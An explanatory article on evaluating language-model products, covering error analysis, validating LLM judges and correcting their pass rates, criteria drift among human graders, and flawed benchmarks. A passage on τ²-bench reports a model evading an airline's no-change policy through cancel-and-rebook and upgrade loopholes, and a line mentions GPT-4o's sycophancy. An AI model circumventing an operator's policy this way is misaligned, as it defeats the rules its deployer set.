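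Most of the other decisions depend on how much work a check takes to build and maintain. Checking word counts takes a few lines of code, so four cases in 100 are enough to justify it. An LLM judge needs 100 or more labelled examples and regular maintenance, so the team builds one only for a fault that it expects to work on repeatedly.

The counts don't measure how much harm each error could do. One of the 14 omissions involves a customer whose power cable smells of burning. Clumsy wording was three times as common as omissions, but the team would be foolish to ignore this one even if it were the only omission in the batch. The team could write several emails that mention a hazard near the end and run the model on them before every release.

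Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests before building a feature, because nobody can predict how a language model will fail. They make an exception for a rule the team already knows it wants, such as never mentioning a competitor. This exception is partly compatible with Anthropic's case for early tests. A team can write a test for a known rule early, but it still has to read outputs to find the faults it didn't expect.

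### How the leasing assistant got from 33% to 95%

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) reports that three types of failure accounted for over 60% of the problems in conversations with Nurture Boss's assistant: awkward conversational flow, failures to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The rescheduling problems mostly involved dates. When people asked for a tour "two weeks from now" or used similar phrases, the assistant failed 66% of the time. The team sorted the date failures into kinds, built tests for them and worked on the assistant until its success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

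Husain's later guide describes how the team built such a test. They listed many ways a customer might mention a date, including awkward ones, and wrote the expected answer beside each. A program gave each phrase to the assistant and compared the date it returned with the expected one. The test has to fix today's date so that "two weeks from now" has one right answer. The guide's simplified example uses 28 August 2025, five months after Husain published the 95% figure, so it illustrates the method rather than reproducing the original test.

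The repair very probably worked, because a rise from 33% to 95% is too large to be luck unless the test was tiny. Husain doesn't say how many phrases were tested, however. The team also chose phrases of a kind it knew caused trouble, and had the list while working on the assistant. The 95% therefore measures only how well the assistant handled kinds of date phrases already known to be difficult. It doesn't measure how many tenants got the appointment they wanted, or whether the assistant improved at anything else.

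Handovers to a human needed a different test. If a tenant writes "I'm confused", the assistant could reasonably transfer the conversation or ask what is unclear, and a coded check can't determine which is better. Jacob, the company's founder, went through conversations where a handover might have been right, gave each a pass or a fail, and wrote down his reasons. Husain used those verdicts and reasons to build an LLM judge.

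### Checking an LLM judge against a person

Before relying on an LLM judge, a team needs evidence that the judge agrees with the expert. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar suggest labelling 100 to 200 outputs for each failure type and dividing them into three sets. The first set, 10% to 20% of the outputs, supplies examples for the judge's prompt. The second, 40% to 45%, is a development set, on which the team tries out versions of the judge and reads the disagreements. The rest form a test set that the team doesn't use until the judge is finished.

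They would like 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails in both of the larger sets. Fails can take a long time to find. At 14 omissions per 100 summaries, the email team would have to read about 700 random summaries to find 100 omissions. The team can save time by searching long emails, but omissions that are easy for a person to find may also be easy for the judge, which would make the judge look better than it is. The expert should also revisit the earliest labels, since people's standards shift as they read (criteria drift).

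Two rates describe how the judge behaves:

- The *true pass rate* (TPR) is the share of outputs the expert passed that the judge also passes.
- The *true fail rate* (TNR) is the share of outputs the expert failed that the judge also fails.

The abbreviations stand for true positive rate and true negative rate. Here "positive" means a pass, as in the newsletter article by Husain and Shankar. Their website now uses "positive" to mean that an error is present, which swaps the two rates. Anyone copying a formula therefore has to check which convention it follows.

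A single accuracy figure can be misleading. If 99% of a product's outputs are good, a judge that passes everything is 99% accurate but never catches a fault.

Suppose the email team's judge passes 38 of the 40 good summaries in the test set and fails 24 of the 40 bad ones. Its TPR is 0.95 and its TNR is 0.60. If four in five summaries of ordinary mail are good, the judge would agree with the expert 88% of the time, even though it passes two in every five bad summaries.

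This kind of leniency seems to be common. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes tests in which 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most had a high TPR and a low TNR: they accepted most feedback whether or not it was right. The tests covered only one task, and a judge given a narrow question and good examples may do better.

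*Validate Evaluator* (2026), a short checklist for the same procedure, sets a target of more than 90% for both rates on the development set. The email team's judge falls well short on one of them. The team should probably return to the development set and read the bad summaries that the judge passed. Perhaps the judge never received the customer's earlier emails, or its instructions asked about overall quality as well as omissions. After changing the judge, the team needs new test examples, because it has already seen the results on the old ones.

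### Correcting the pass rate

Sometimes a team needs an estimate before it has a better judge. Suppose the email team runs this judge on 1,000 new summaries and it passes 840. If 800 of the summaries are actually good, the judge passes 95% of those (760) and wrongly passes 40% of the 200 bad ones (80), for a total of 840. An observed pass rate of 84% therefore corresponds to a real one of 80%.

In general,

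observed pass rate = TPR × real pass rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − real pass rate)

and solving for the real pass rate gives

real pass rate = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With the team's numbers, this is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 0.80. Swapping 0.95 and 0.60 would give 144%, an obvious error because the rate can't exceed 100%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The software library *judgy*, connected with Husain and Shankar's course, applies it to LLM judges.

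*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected scores are too high when the real pass rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above. For the email judge, that point is about 89%. An imperfect judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the team raised the real pass rate from 80% to 90%, the observed rate would rise only from 84% to 89.5%.

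The corrected 80% is still a rough estimate, because the team measured TPR and TNR on only 40 summaries each. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 69% to 97%, which includes both the original 84% and the 86% implied by the developer's first count of 14 omissions in 100. In this example, learning how uncertain the estimate is matters more than correcting it by four points.

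Most of the uncertainty comes from the TPR, even though the TNR is the weaker rate, because most of the summaries are good and a small error in the TPR affects all the good ones. Labelling more good summaries would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten outputs of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

### When the correction is unstable

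The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, measures how much better the judge is than chance. For a judge that passes outputs at random, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. With a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the observed pass rate moves the estimate by ten percentage points. The formula can also return a pass rate below 0% or above 100%. Lee and colleagues require TPR + TNR to exceed 1, but an estimate is of little practical use when the sum is only slightly above 1.

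Comparing two models or two versions of a prompt is harder. Labelling is slow, so a team may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of good and bad outputs changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when those errors depend on which model wrote the output.

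Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam set. Gemma was really ahead by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
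| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the mistake much larger. The judge's TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use.

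Fiedler also tried a method that starts from the pass rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's scores only to adjust it, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. This put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares the Rogan–Gladen formula with alternatives. But when the judge is this bad, a better judge or more human labels would help more.

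Fiedler chose biology as a contrast to mathematics, where the judges did better, so most comparisons may go less badly than the biology one. But even in mathematics, the correction with shared rates showed Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were practically tied. The email team faces a similar risk whenever it rewrites its prompt, because a new prompt may produce longer, more confident summaries, and the judge may be worse at spotting what they leave out. The team needs to label some summaries from the new version before it trusts a comparison with the old one.

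### Keeping discovery and measurement apart

The 100 summaries in which the developer found the failure types are a poor basis for reporting progress, partly because the team has been adjusting the prompt to suit them. The team might add an instruction to mention hot cables and pass the test, yet still get a summary that omits the next customer's report of a leaking kettle.

Selecting only the failures creates a second problem, which is that the score can rise even if nobody changes the tool. Suppose the team turns its 40 faulty cases into a test. Outputs vary from run to run, so suppose also that the tool summarizes each of these emails badly 70% of the time. Running the same tool again should produce about 28 bad summaries and 12 good ones. The score rises from 0% to 30% without any improvement, because the team picked only emails that the tool had summarized badly the first time.

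The team can still run the old cases before each release to catch faults that return, and look into any that fail. To estimate how often customers get a bad summary, it should draw new emails at random and score those. hamel.dev similarly separates a small, hand-picked set that developers run on every change from a sample of live traffic that they monitor. It also suggests that a 70% pass rate can be better than 100%, because the team learns little from a test that every output passes. That is reasonable for the hand-picked set, but a manager might mistake the figure for the share of satisfied customers and worry needlessly.

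Once the team has used those emails to change the prompt, the emails become part of the discovery set, and the team needs a new sample for the next report. The same rule explains why there are three sets of labels for the judge.

### Growing the test alongside the prompt

If reading keeps turning up new faults, the test has to keep changing too. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a system for developing a prompt and its test set together. Lee and Kahng had interviewed five practitioners, who mostly judged changes by quickly looking at a few outputs because formal review took too long. One could get a full human review only about once a month.

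The system starts with the current prompt and generates inputs that the prompt may not cover clearly. In Lee and Kahng's example, a bank's chatbot refuses to answer a question about managing a credit score while applying for jobs because it says the question is about employment. The user marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason, perhaps that the bot should answer questions about credit scores whatever else the customer mentions. The system then generates three similar questions to test whether the reason applies more widely, and suggests a change to the prompt. All the examples go into the test set. The system runs the new prompt on the whole set and shows the old and new answers side by side. An LLM judge gives provisional marks, which the user can override.

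To test the idea, the researchers recruited 16 people through university mailing lists in South Korea. Each person wrote instructions for a comment-moderation model twice, once with the full system and once with a simpler editor, and had up to ten minutes each time. One task concerned a campus forum and the other restaurant reviews, and the researchers balanced the order. Everyone began with three test examples. After each task, participants labelled 20 real comments that they had not used while writing, and the researchers checked how well the finished prompt's results matched those labels.

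| Average result | Simpler editor | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the test set | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Saved versions of the prompt | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| Words in the final prompt | 81.2 | 111.1 |
| Match with participants' own labels (F₁) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The number of versions didn't differ significantly, but the other three measures did. The examples from the full system also revealed errors more often. Participants marked the model's answer as wrong on 52% of them, compared with 27% of those from the simpler editor.

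The 20 unseen comments make this a better test than most in this area. The system also displays a score for each prompt on the growing test set, but that score would have been weaker evidence. The examples in that set shaped the prompt, and the LLM judge that helps produce the score learns from the user's labels on them.

The study can't establish that growing a test set caused the improvement. Participants with the simpler editor could also add examples, but they had to think of them unaided, and they had no generated inputs or suggested changes to the prompt. The improvement could come from any or all of these differences. Ten minutes is also a short time. Only three of the 20 comments were clear violations and eight more were deliberately borderline, so a few changed labels could noticeably shift a participant's F₁ score.

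Lee and Kahng also ran simulations in which fixed rules stood in for moderators with different policies. Accuracy on the unseen comments rose from 0.41 to 0.52 after one round of changes, reached 0.59 after seven and then levelled off. That is still poor for a decision with only two possible answers. Lee and Kahng suspect that the remaining errors lay close to the boundaries of each policy. Real moderators might also have changed their policies along the way, which the simulations did not allow for.

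A growing test set makes scores hard to compare over time. If version three of a prompt passes 9 of 10 examples and version five passes 15 of 20, the prompt may have improved while the test became harder. A team can find out which version handles the known cases better by running both on all 20 examples, as the system does with the current and previous prompts.

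## Why do people change their standards as they read?

People who grade outputs often change their standards as they read, unlike the simulated moderators in Lee and Kahng's experiment, who kept to one policy throughout. They start with a list of criteria, read twenty or thirty outputs, and finish with a longer list, or with the same list but a different idea of what it requires. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this change *criteria drift*.

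### The EvalGen study

Shankar and her co-authors noticed drift while testing EvalGen, an extension of ChainForge that helps developers write automatic checks. A model suggests criteria based on the developer's prompt, and the developer can edit them, delete them or add more. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks.

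Nine people who had built software on language models took part after answering a Twitter post. They had to develop checks for a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The prompt also told the model not to extract hashtags. Participants worked with outputs for 100 tweets for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud. Three changed the prompt, including one who switched to a different task.

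Participants could ask for suggested criteria, write their own, or grade at least five outputs before choosing any. Six asked for suggestions, one wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions, and two graded first. One of those two said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the prompt. Some who hadn't graded first regretted it. "You should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first," one said.

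The researchers describe a circular process in which people need criteria to grade outputs but get many of those criteria by grading. Several participants sounded doubtful as they graded, saying "I guess" or a questioning "sure", because they were still working out what they wanted. Several also changed earlier grades.

Drift took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. They added new criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

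Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but they disagreed about what it meant. One noticed that the model sometimes copied a tag such as #justdoit and sometimes dropped the symbol, giving "Nike" for #Nike, and began to wonder whether dropping the symbol was acceptable. Another decided that Nike shouldn't appear at all if it came from a hashtag. A third wanted Nike in the list without the symbol. EvalGen gave the last two participants the same check for the # character, which matched the third's grades but not the second's. More grading wouldn't have helped, because all the candidate checks were based on the same interpretation of the criterion.

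One participant twice failed outputs they thought were fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This is good practice for someone labelling data to a fixed standard, but it meant the grades no longer recorded what the participant thought.

At the end, participants rated how well the checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. The two participants who had graded first gave a 4 and a 5, but two people are too few to show that grading first helps.

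The researchers conclude that nobody can completely determine criteria before people judge outputs, which is a broad claim to base on nine people and one task. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adjusting them to the model's behaviour. They compare grading to the work of judges in court, whose standards keep developing as new cases arrive. They may be right, but a 40-minute session is too short to show whether the criteria would eventually settle. All nine participants also looked over the table of 100 outputs before they opened EvalGen, so nobody in the study wrote criteria before seeing outputs.

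### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria people wrote before seeing model outputs with the criteria they had after reading some. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had been helped by a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked through three scenarios in one field, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. They read the prompt and spent about ten minutes writing criteria. Then they spent about fifteen minutes reading three outputs, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and adding to or revising their criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

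Here are the average numbers of criteria for some of the nutrition themes. The "after" figures include only criteria that people or models added or revised after seeing the outputs.

| Theme | Dietitians, before → after | Lay users, before → after | Models, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is easy to understand | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
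| Safety of diets | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Asks follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Personal to the user | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.4 | 2.4 → 1.2 |
| Information about diet | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.4 → 2.4 | 10.0 → 6.4 |
| All 17 themes added together | 22.4 → 25.6 | 19.2 → 14.0 | 27.2 → 23.4 |

The dietitians' criteria changed most on whether the output was easy to understand. None of them wrote a criterion about this from the prompt alone, but they averaged more than four after reading outputs. They had started with professional knowledge, such as how much fibre a cereal should contain. The maths teachers likewise had no criteria for visual formatting before they saw outputs and averaged 1.8 afterwards.

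It is harder to tell which criteria people dropped. The number of dietitians' criteria about follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the dietitians may have been satisfied with the criteria they had already written rather than abandoning them. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete outputs narrowed people's attention and made some criteria seem less relevant, which is plausible, but these counts can't confirm it.

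People added many of their new criteria in response to particular faults in the outputs. After an output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling to someone who wanted to lose weight, a dietitian added a rule against both. A teacher read a long explanation of the discriminant, part of the quadratic formula, and added that the output shouldn't describe what the discriminant does. Lay users asked for missing details such as a calorie threshold. The models mostly wrote criteria that described what the outputs already contained. One model added that a response should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

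People also turned features they liked in the outputs into criteria. Experts who had seen a well-organised output asked for bulleted lists, and those who had seen encouraging language asked for encouragement. The criteria of experts, lay users and models became more alike at this stage.

Nobody in the study spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking about the prompt without seeing outputs, so people might have thought of some of the later criteria anyway. The researchers also didn't test whether either set of criteria led to better evaluations.

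### Learning or anchoring?

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they observed real drift or something closer to overfitting, in which people tailored their criteria too closely to three particular outputs. The same question applies to the two EvalGen participants who relaxed "all" to "most". They may have learned, for example, that a list with one stray common noun was still useful to them. Or they may have been *anchoring*, letting the model's usual performance set their standard. If the model had extracted only proper nouns, they might have kept "all".

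A change in wording doesn't show whether the outputs reminded readers of a standard they already held or gave them a new one. The content of a new criterion is a little more informative. A reader who asks for something that none of the outputs contains can't have copied it from them. For example, the dietitian who wrote the rule against the paleo diet already knew why the diet was a bad idea, and the output merely prompted them to write the rule down. A request for bulleted lists is more ambiguous when the reader has already seen one in an output.

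An experiment could better distinguish learning from anchoring. Researchers could give two groups the same task, show one group outputs from a weak model and the other outputs from a strong one, and ask both to revise their criteria. The groups would then swap outputs and revise again. If people were learning what they need, the two groups should end up with similar criteria, because both would have seen the same outputs. If they were anchoring on the first outputs they saw, the group that started with the weak model should remain more lenient.

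A measure of success that doesn't depend on the reader's opinion would also help. The invented email team could record whether support staff take the right action after reading a summary, then check whether the original or the revised criteria predict this better. If the revised criteria predict it worse, the revision didn't improve them, even if it felt sensible.

None of the studies here runs the full experiment, but several provide part of the evidence. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people repeatedly revised a prompt for labelling data while reading the model's labels, without access to the correct ones. After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Revising prompts isn't quite the same as revising criteria, but the result is a reason not to assume that each round of reading brings people closer to the truth. When the researchers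 also showed participants the model's explanations, the participants' labels became more alike. The explanations may have clarified the task, or everyone may have been following the model.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) interprets changing standards more favourably. Annotators labelled techniques of social influence in the same material twice. The total number of labels hardly changed (from 1,821 to 1,816), but on average they kept only 65% of their labels for each technique. They tended to replace broad, intuitive labels such as "liking" with more specific ones, which the paper treats as a sign of growing skill. That may well be right, though more specific labels aren't necessarily more accurate.

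In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the changes in evaluators' standards look less like learning. Over three rounds, evaluators merged several criteria into a few general impressions and tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

Some changes may be random variation rather than learning or anchoring. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. The team included one idea both times without telling them. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. Individual ratings were so unsteady that a person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident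 that the person had changed their mind.

Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of noise than of drift, so a reader who reverses a grade hasn't necessarily changed a criterion. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. This is only partial evidence against the idea that standards are always changing, because participants had a fixed list of eight qualities and couldn't add new criteria, which were half of the drift seen in EvalGen.

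People can also change their criteria to get the result they want. *Constructed Criteria*, a psychology paper on job discrimination, reports three studies in which participants considered men and women for jobs stereotypically associated with one gender. Participants redefined the job's requirements to match whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had. When they committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. Choosing between models differs from choosing between people, but a developer who hopes the cheaper model will win has a similar temptation to decide, halfway through reading, that brevity matters most if that model's outputs are shorter.

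My best reading of this evidence would be too neat if it picked one cause.

Readers who add a criterion for something the outputs lack mostly seem to be learning from what they read. Lowering a threshold, or requiring whatever a good-looking output contained, is much harder to defend without outside evidence.

Other recent work does more to support the observation that standards change than to explain it. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, experts made their criteria more descriptive after seeing a chatbot's outputs beside an LLM judge's scores. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, cites criteria drift as a reason to derive criteria from examples, but that citation is not independent evidence of drift.

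### Standards that rise over months

The largest study of changing standards is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. On this public website, people write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". All the votes analysed were on pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed.

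For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People's verdicts on whether an answer was good enough changed, but in 2024, when they did choose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start.

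The rise also appeared within individual voters, identified only by network address, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it. Harder prompts don't seem to explain it either, since the rise remained after the researchers controlled for language, topic and difficulty. However, they didn't have the text of the prompts, so they couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions.

Voters who had just seen a strong model weren't harsher on the next pair, so the last output someone reads doesn't seem to anchor their standards. People who came to the site later were harsher from the first vote recorded under their address. They presumably got their standards from using other AI systems, but Chen and colleagues had no record of what else people had used, and can't tell whether voters demanded more or just noticed more faults.

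This drift made standards stricter, whereas the two EvalGen participants became more lenient. In both cases, people may have adjusted their standards to what models could deliver. That can be reasonable, since someone who learns that a better summary is possible has a good reason to stop accepting a worse one.

Standards can also change because a product improves. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe earlier experiments in which people judged whether coloured dots were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling more of the purplish ones blue. Judgements of threatening faces and unethical research proposals shifted in a similar way. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports the same pattern for symptoms of mental illness, with small effects. A reader on the email team might start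 to fail borderline summaries once the worst ones are gone, and conclude that the tool has hardly improved.

The effect is most reliable when the standard is vague and nobody tells people whether they are right, which is often the case when people read model outputs. It reversed when Lyu and colleagues asked people to identify abnormal blood cells and gave them feedback on every answer. As abnormal cells became rarer, both novices and medical professionals became more reluctant to report them. Without feedback, neither group showed much of this reluctance.

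### Rubrics, old grades and comparisons

Criteria drift is sometimes taken as a reason not to write a rubric until people have read outputs. The evidence better supports writing one early and expecting to revise it. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria from the prompt alone, so that the criteria reflect professional standards, and return later to examine outputs slowly for errors and omissions. Nobody has tested this workflow in practice. Still, an early draft costs little, and it gives the team something to compare later versions with. (Treating the draft as final causes problems of its own.)

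Both research teams draw on teaching practice. Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors revise their rubrics as they mark, while Szymanski's team cites advice to write a rubric before looking at any student's work. A teacher can do both, as long as they re-mark the early papers.

Who writes the early draft also matters. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judged which of two answers was better in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by a model. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

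When a criterion changes, the team should record the old wording, the new wording, the output that prompted the change and the reason. A colleague can check a reason such as "staff can still act on this", whereas "the model rarely manages this" may indicate anchoring. Hiding which model or version wrote each output makes it harder to adjust the criteria in favour of a preferred one.

Changing a criterion also makes some old grades out of date. If the developer on the email team decides at row 40 that a summary must mention repeated complaints, the first 39 grades follow a different rule. The developer may not have to reread all 39 summaries. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes relabelling old items automatically where the new definition allows it and sending people only a selection of the ambiguous ones. Here, a program could find the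 customers who had written before, and the developer would reread only the summaries of their emails.

An LLM judge may not follow a change in the criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for health conversations and left the responses alone. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so in only 17% of cases for one set of responses and 32% for another. A small model had written the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, though the researchers checked them by hand. A team that edits its criterion needs to check the judge against human grades again. It should do the same after changing the judge model, because a new version can change the scores even if the standard stays the same, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026).

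To compare versions over time, a team needs to keep the old outputs as well as the old scores. Suppose the email team's reader passes 80 of 100 summaries in March and 78 of 100 from a new version in June. The tool seems slightly worse. But if the reader also regrades the March summaries in June, mixed in with the new ones and without dates, and now passes only 70, the new version is ahead by 78 to 70 under the June standard. With 100 summaries from each version, an eight-point gap could still be chance, but it isn't caused by a change in the reader's standard between March and June.

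Zhang and colleagues found that having people rate the same item twice can show that an apparent improvement isn't real. They used the first round of ratings to tune a system that selected research ideas, and the ideas it selected next scored 0.29 points higher. But the repeated idea, which was the same in both rounds, had gone up by 0.44. After they subtracted each person's change on that idea, no gain remained. One repeated item per person gives a noisy estimate of how much their standards changed, so a team should regrade several dozen items.

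The method also works on a large scale. Chen and colleagues examined 18 unchanged models, 17 of which appeared to be getting significantly worse. The average apparent decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month, which fell to 0.19 after subtracting the monthly change measured on other models' pairs. They advise platforms to publish the current verdict alongside the corrected one, because the corrected score would hide any real increase in what users need.

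## What goes wrong when a benchmark is fixed too early?

A benchmark is one way to stop standards from drifting, but it also preserves anything its designers misunderstood when they finalized it.

A benchmark is fixed too early if nobody has yet read enough outputs to know what a good one looks like and how the bad ones go wrong. Many benchmark faults have nothing to do with timing, since a programmer can write bad grading code at any point in a project. When a benchmark turns out to be faulty, it is worth asking whether reading outputs first would have exposed the problem, or whether checking the code and instructions would have been enough.

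### Measuring something nobody has settled

hamel.dev gives the example of a support agent that hands refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. A grader that checks for compliance with the policy would pass all of these conversations. After reading a few, the team might realise that customers find the handover frustrating. It then has to decide whether the construct is obedience to the policy or good service, and the grader it already has can only measure obedience.

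The same uncertainty affects τ²-bench (tau2-bench), a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help and the agent has to follow a company's written policy. In the airline section, the policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader passes only a refusal. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes two workarounds that lowered the model's score. Sometimes the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. In other cases it upgraded the customer to a cabin that permitted flight changes, changed the flight, and sometimes planned to move the customer back down afterwards.

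Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents says of this behaviour that the model "actually came up with a better solution for the user", but the system card describes the upgrade as a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". An airline that sells cheap, inflexible tickets would probably agree with the grader. When Anthropic tried a policy that explicitly ruled out every route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. A low score there could mean that a model ignored the policy or that it read the policy closely enough to find a loophole.

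Published benchmarks are often vague about what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recruited 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, but considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, as is common with constructs such as "harmlessness". Together, these figures suggest that only about 41% of the benchmarks offered a definition that most people in the field would accept. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence that they measured the intended construct.

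These percentages are rough. Two expert reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on whether a paper defined its construct only 54% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They evidently had different ideas of what counts as a definition.

A team with a second measure can check whether its score tracks the intended construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two usual checks. Scores from different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (*convergent validity*), and they should be less closely related to scores from tests of something else (*discriminant validity*). For the invented email team, the benchmark score should rise when support staff take the right action more often. If the score tracks the length of the summaries more closely than what staff do, the benchmark is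 mainly measuring length.

### Faults without a test

Husain and Shankar's main objection to writing tests first is that language models have "infinite surface area for potential failures". This is an exaggeration, at least in practice, since three types of failure accounted for most of the problems with their leasing assistant, but a team still has to find out which types those are. Nobody on the email team would have guessed that the tool leaves out safety hazards mentioned late in a message about descaling.

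According to hamel.dev, reviewers using a rubric can also become so absorbed in checking each item that they overlook faults it doesn't list. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, partly blame this mistake on evaluation tools that push teams towards generic metrics. Neither page reports an experiment on reviewers' attention, but starting with open coding should reduce the risk of overlooking faults.

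The choice of inputs can hide faults as well. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that success on these questions wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. In their review, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from easily obtained data, and another 27.0% took some.

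Testing only the cases where a behaviour is wanted leaves another gap. If a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. Anthropic's developers therefore tested both cases when they added web search to Claude.ai. The model should search for today's weather but answer from memory when someone asks who founded Apple. The developers revised the prompt and the tests many times to find the right balance. Even a large laboratory can lack a test for an important fault, as OpenAI did with sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

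Fixed tests can also miss improvements. Qodo, a code review start-up, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built new tests to capture those gains.

### Graders that reject good answers

The best-known recent case is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In late 2025, the benchmark's developers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%, and about a week later they raised the same model's score to 95%. Anthropic's guide attributes the change mostly to faulty grading, but the developers' account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, breaks down the causes differently.

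| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 with the developers' standard scaffold | 42% |
| Opus 4.5 with Claude Code as the scaffold | 78% |
| The same run, with eight tasks regraded by hand and one removed | 95% |

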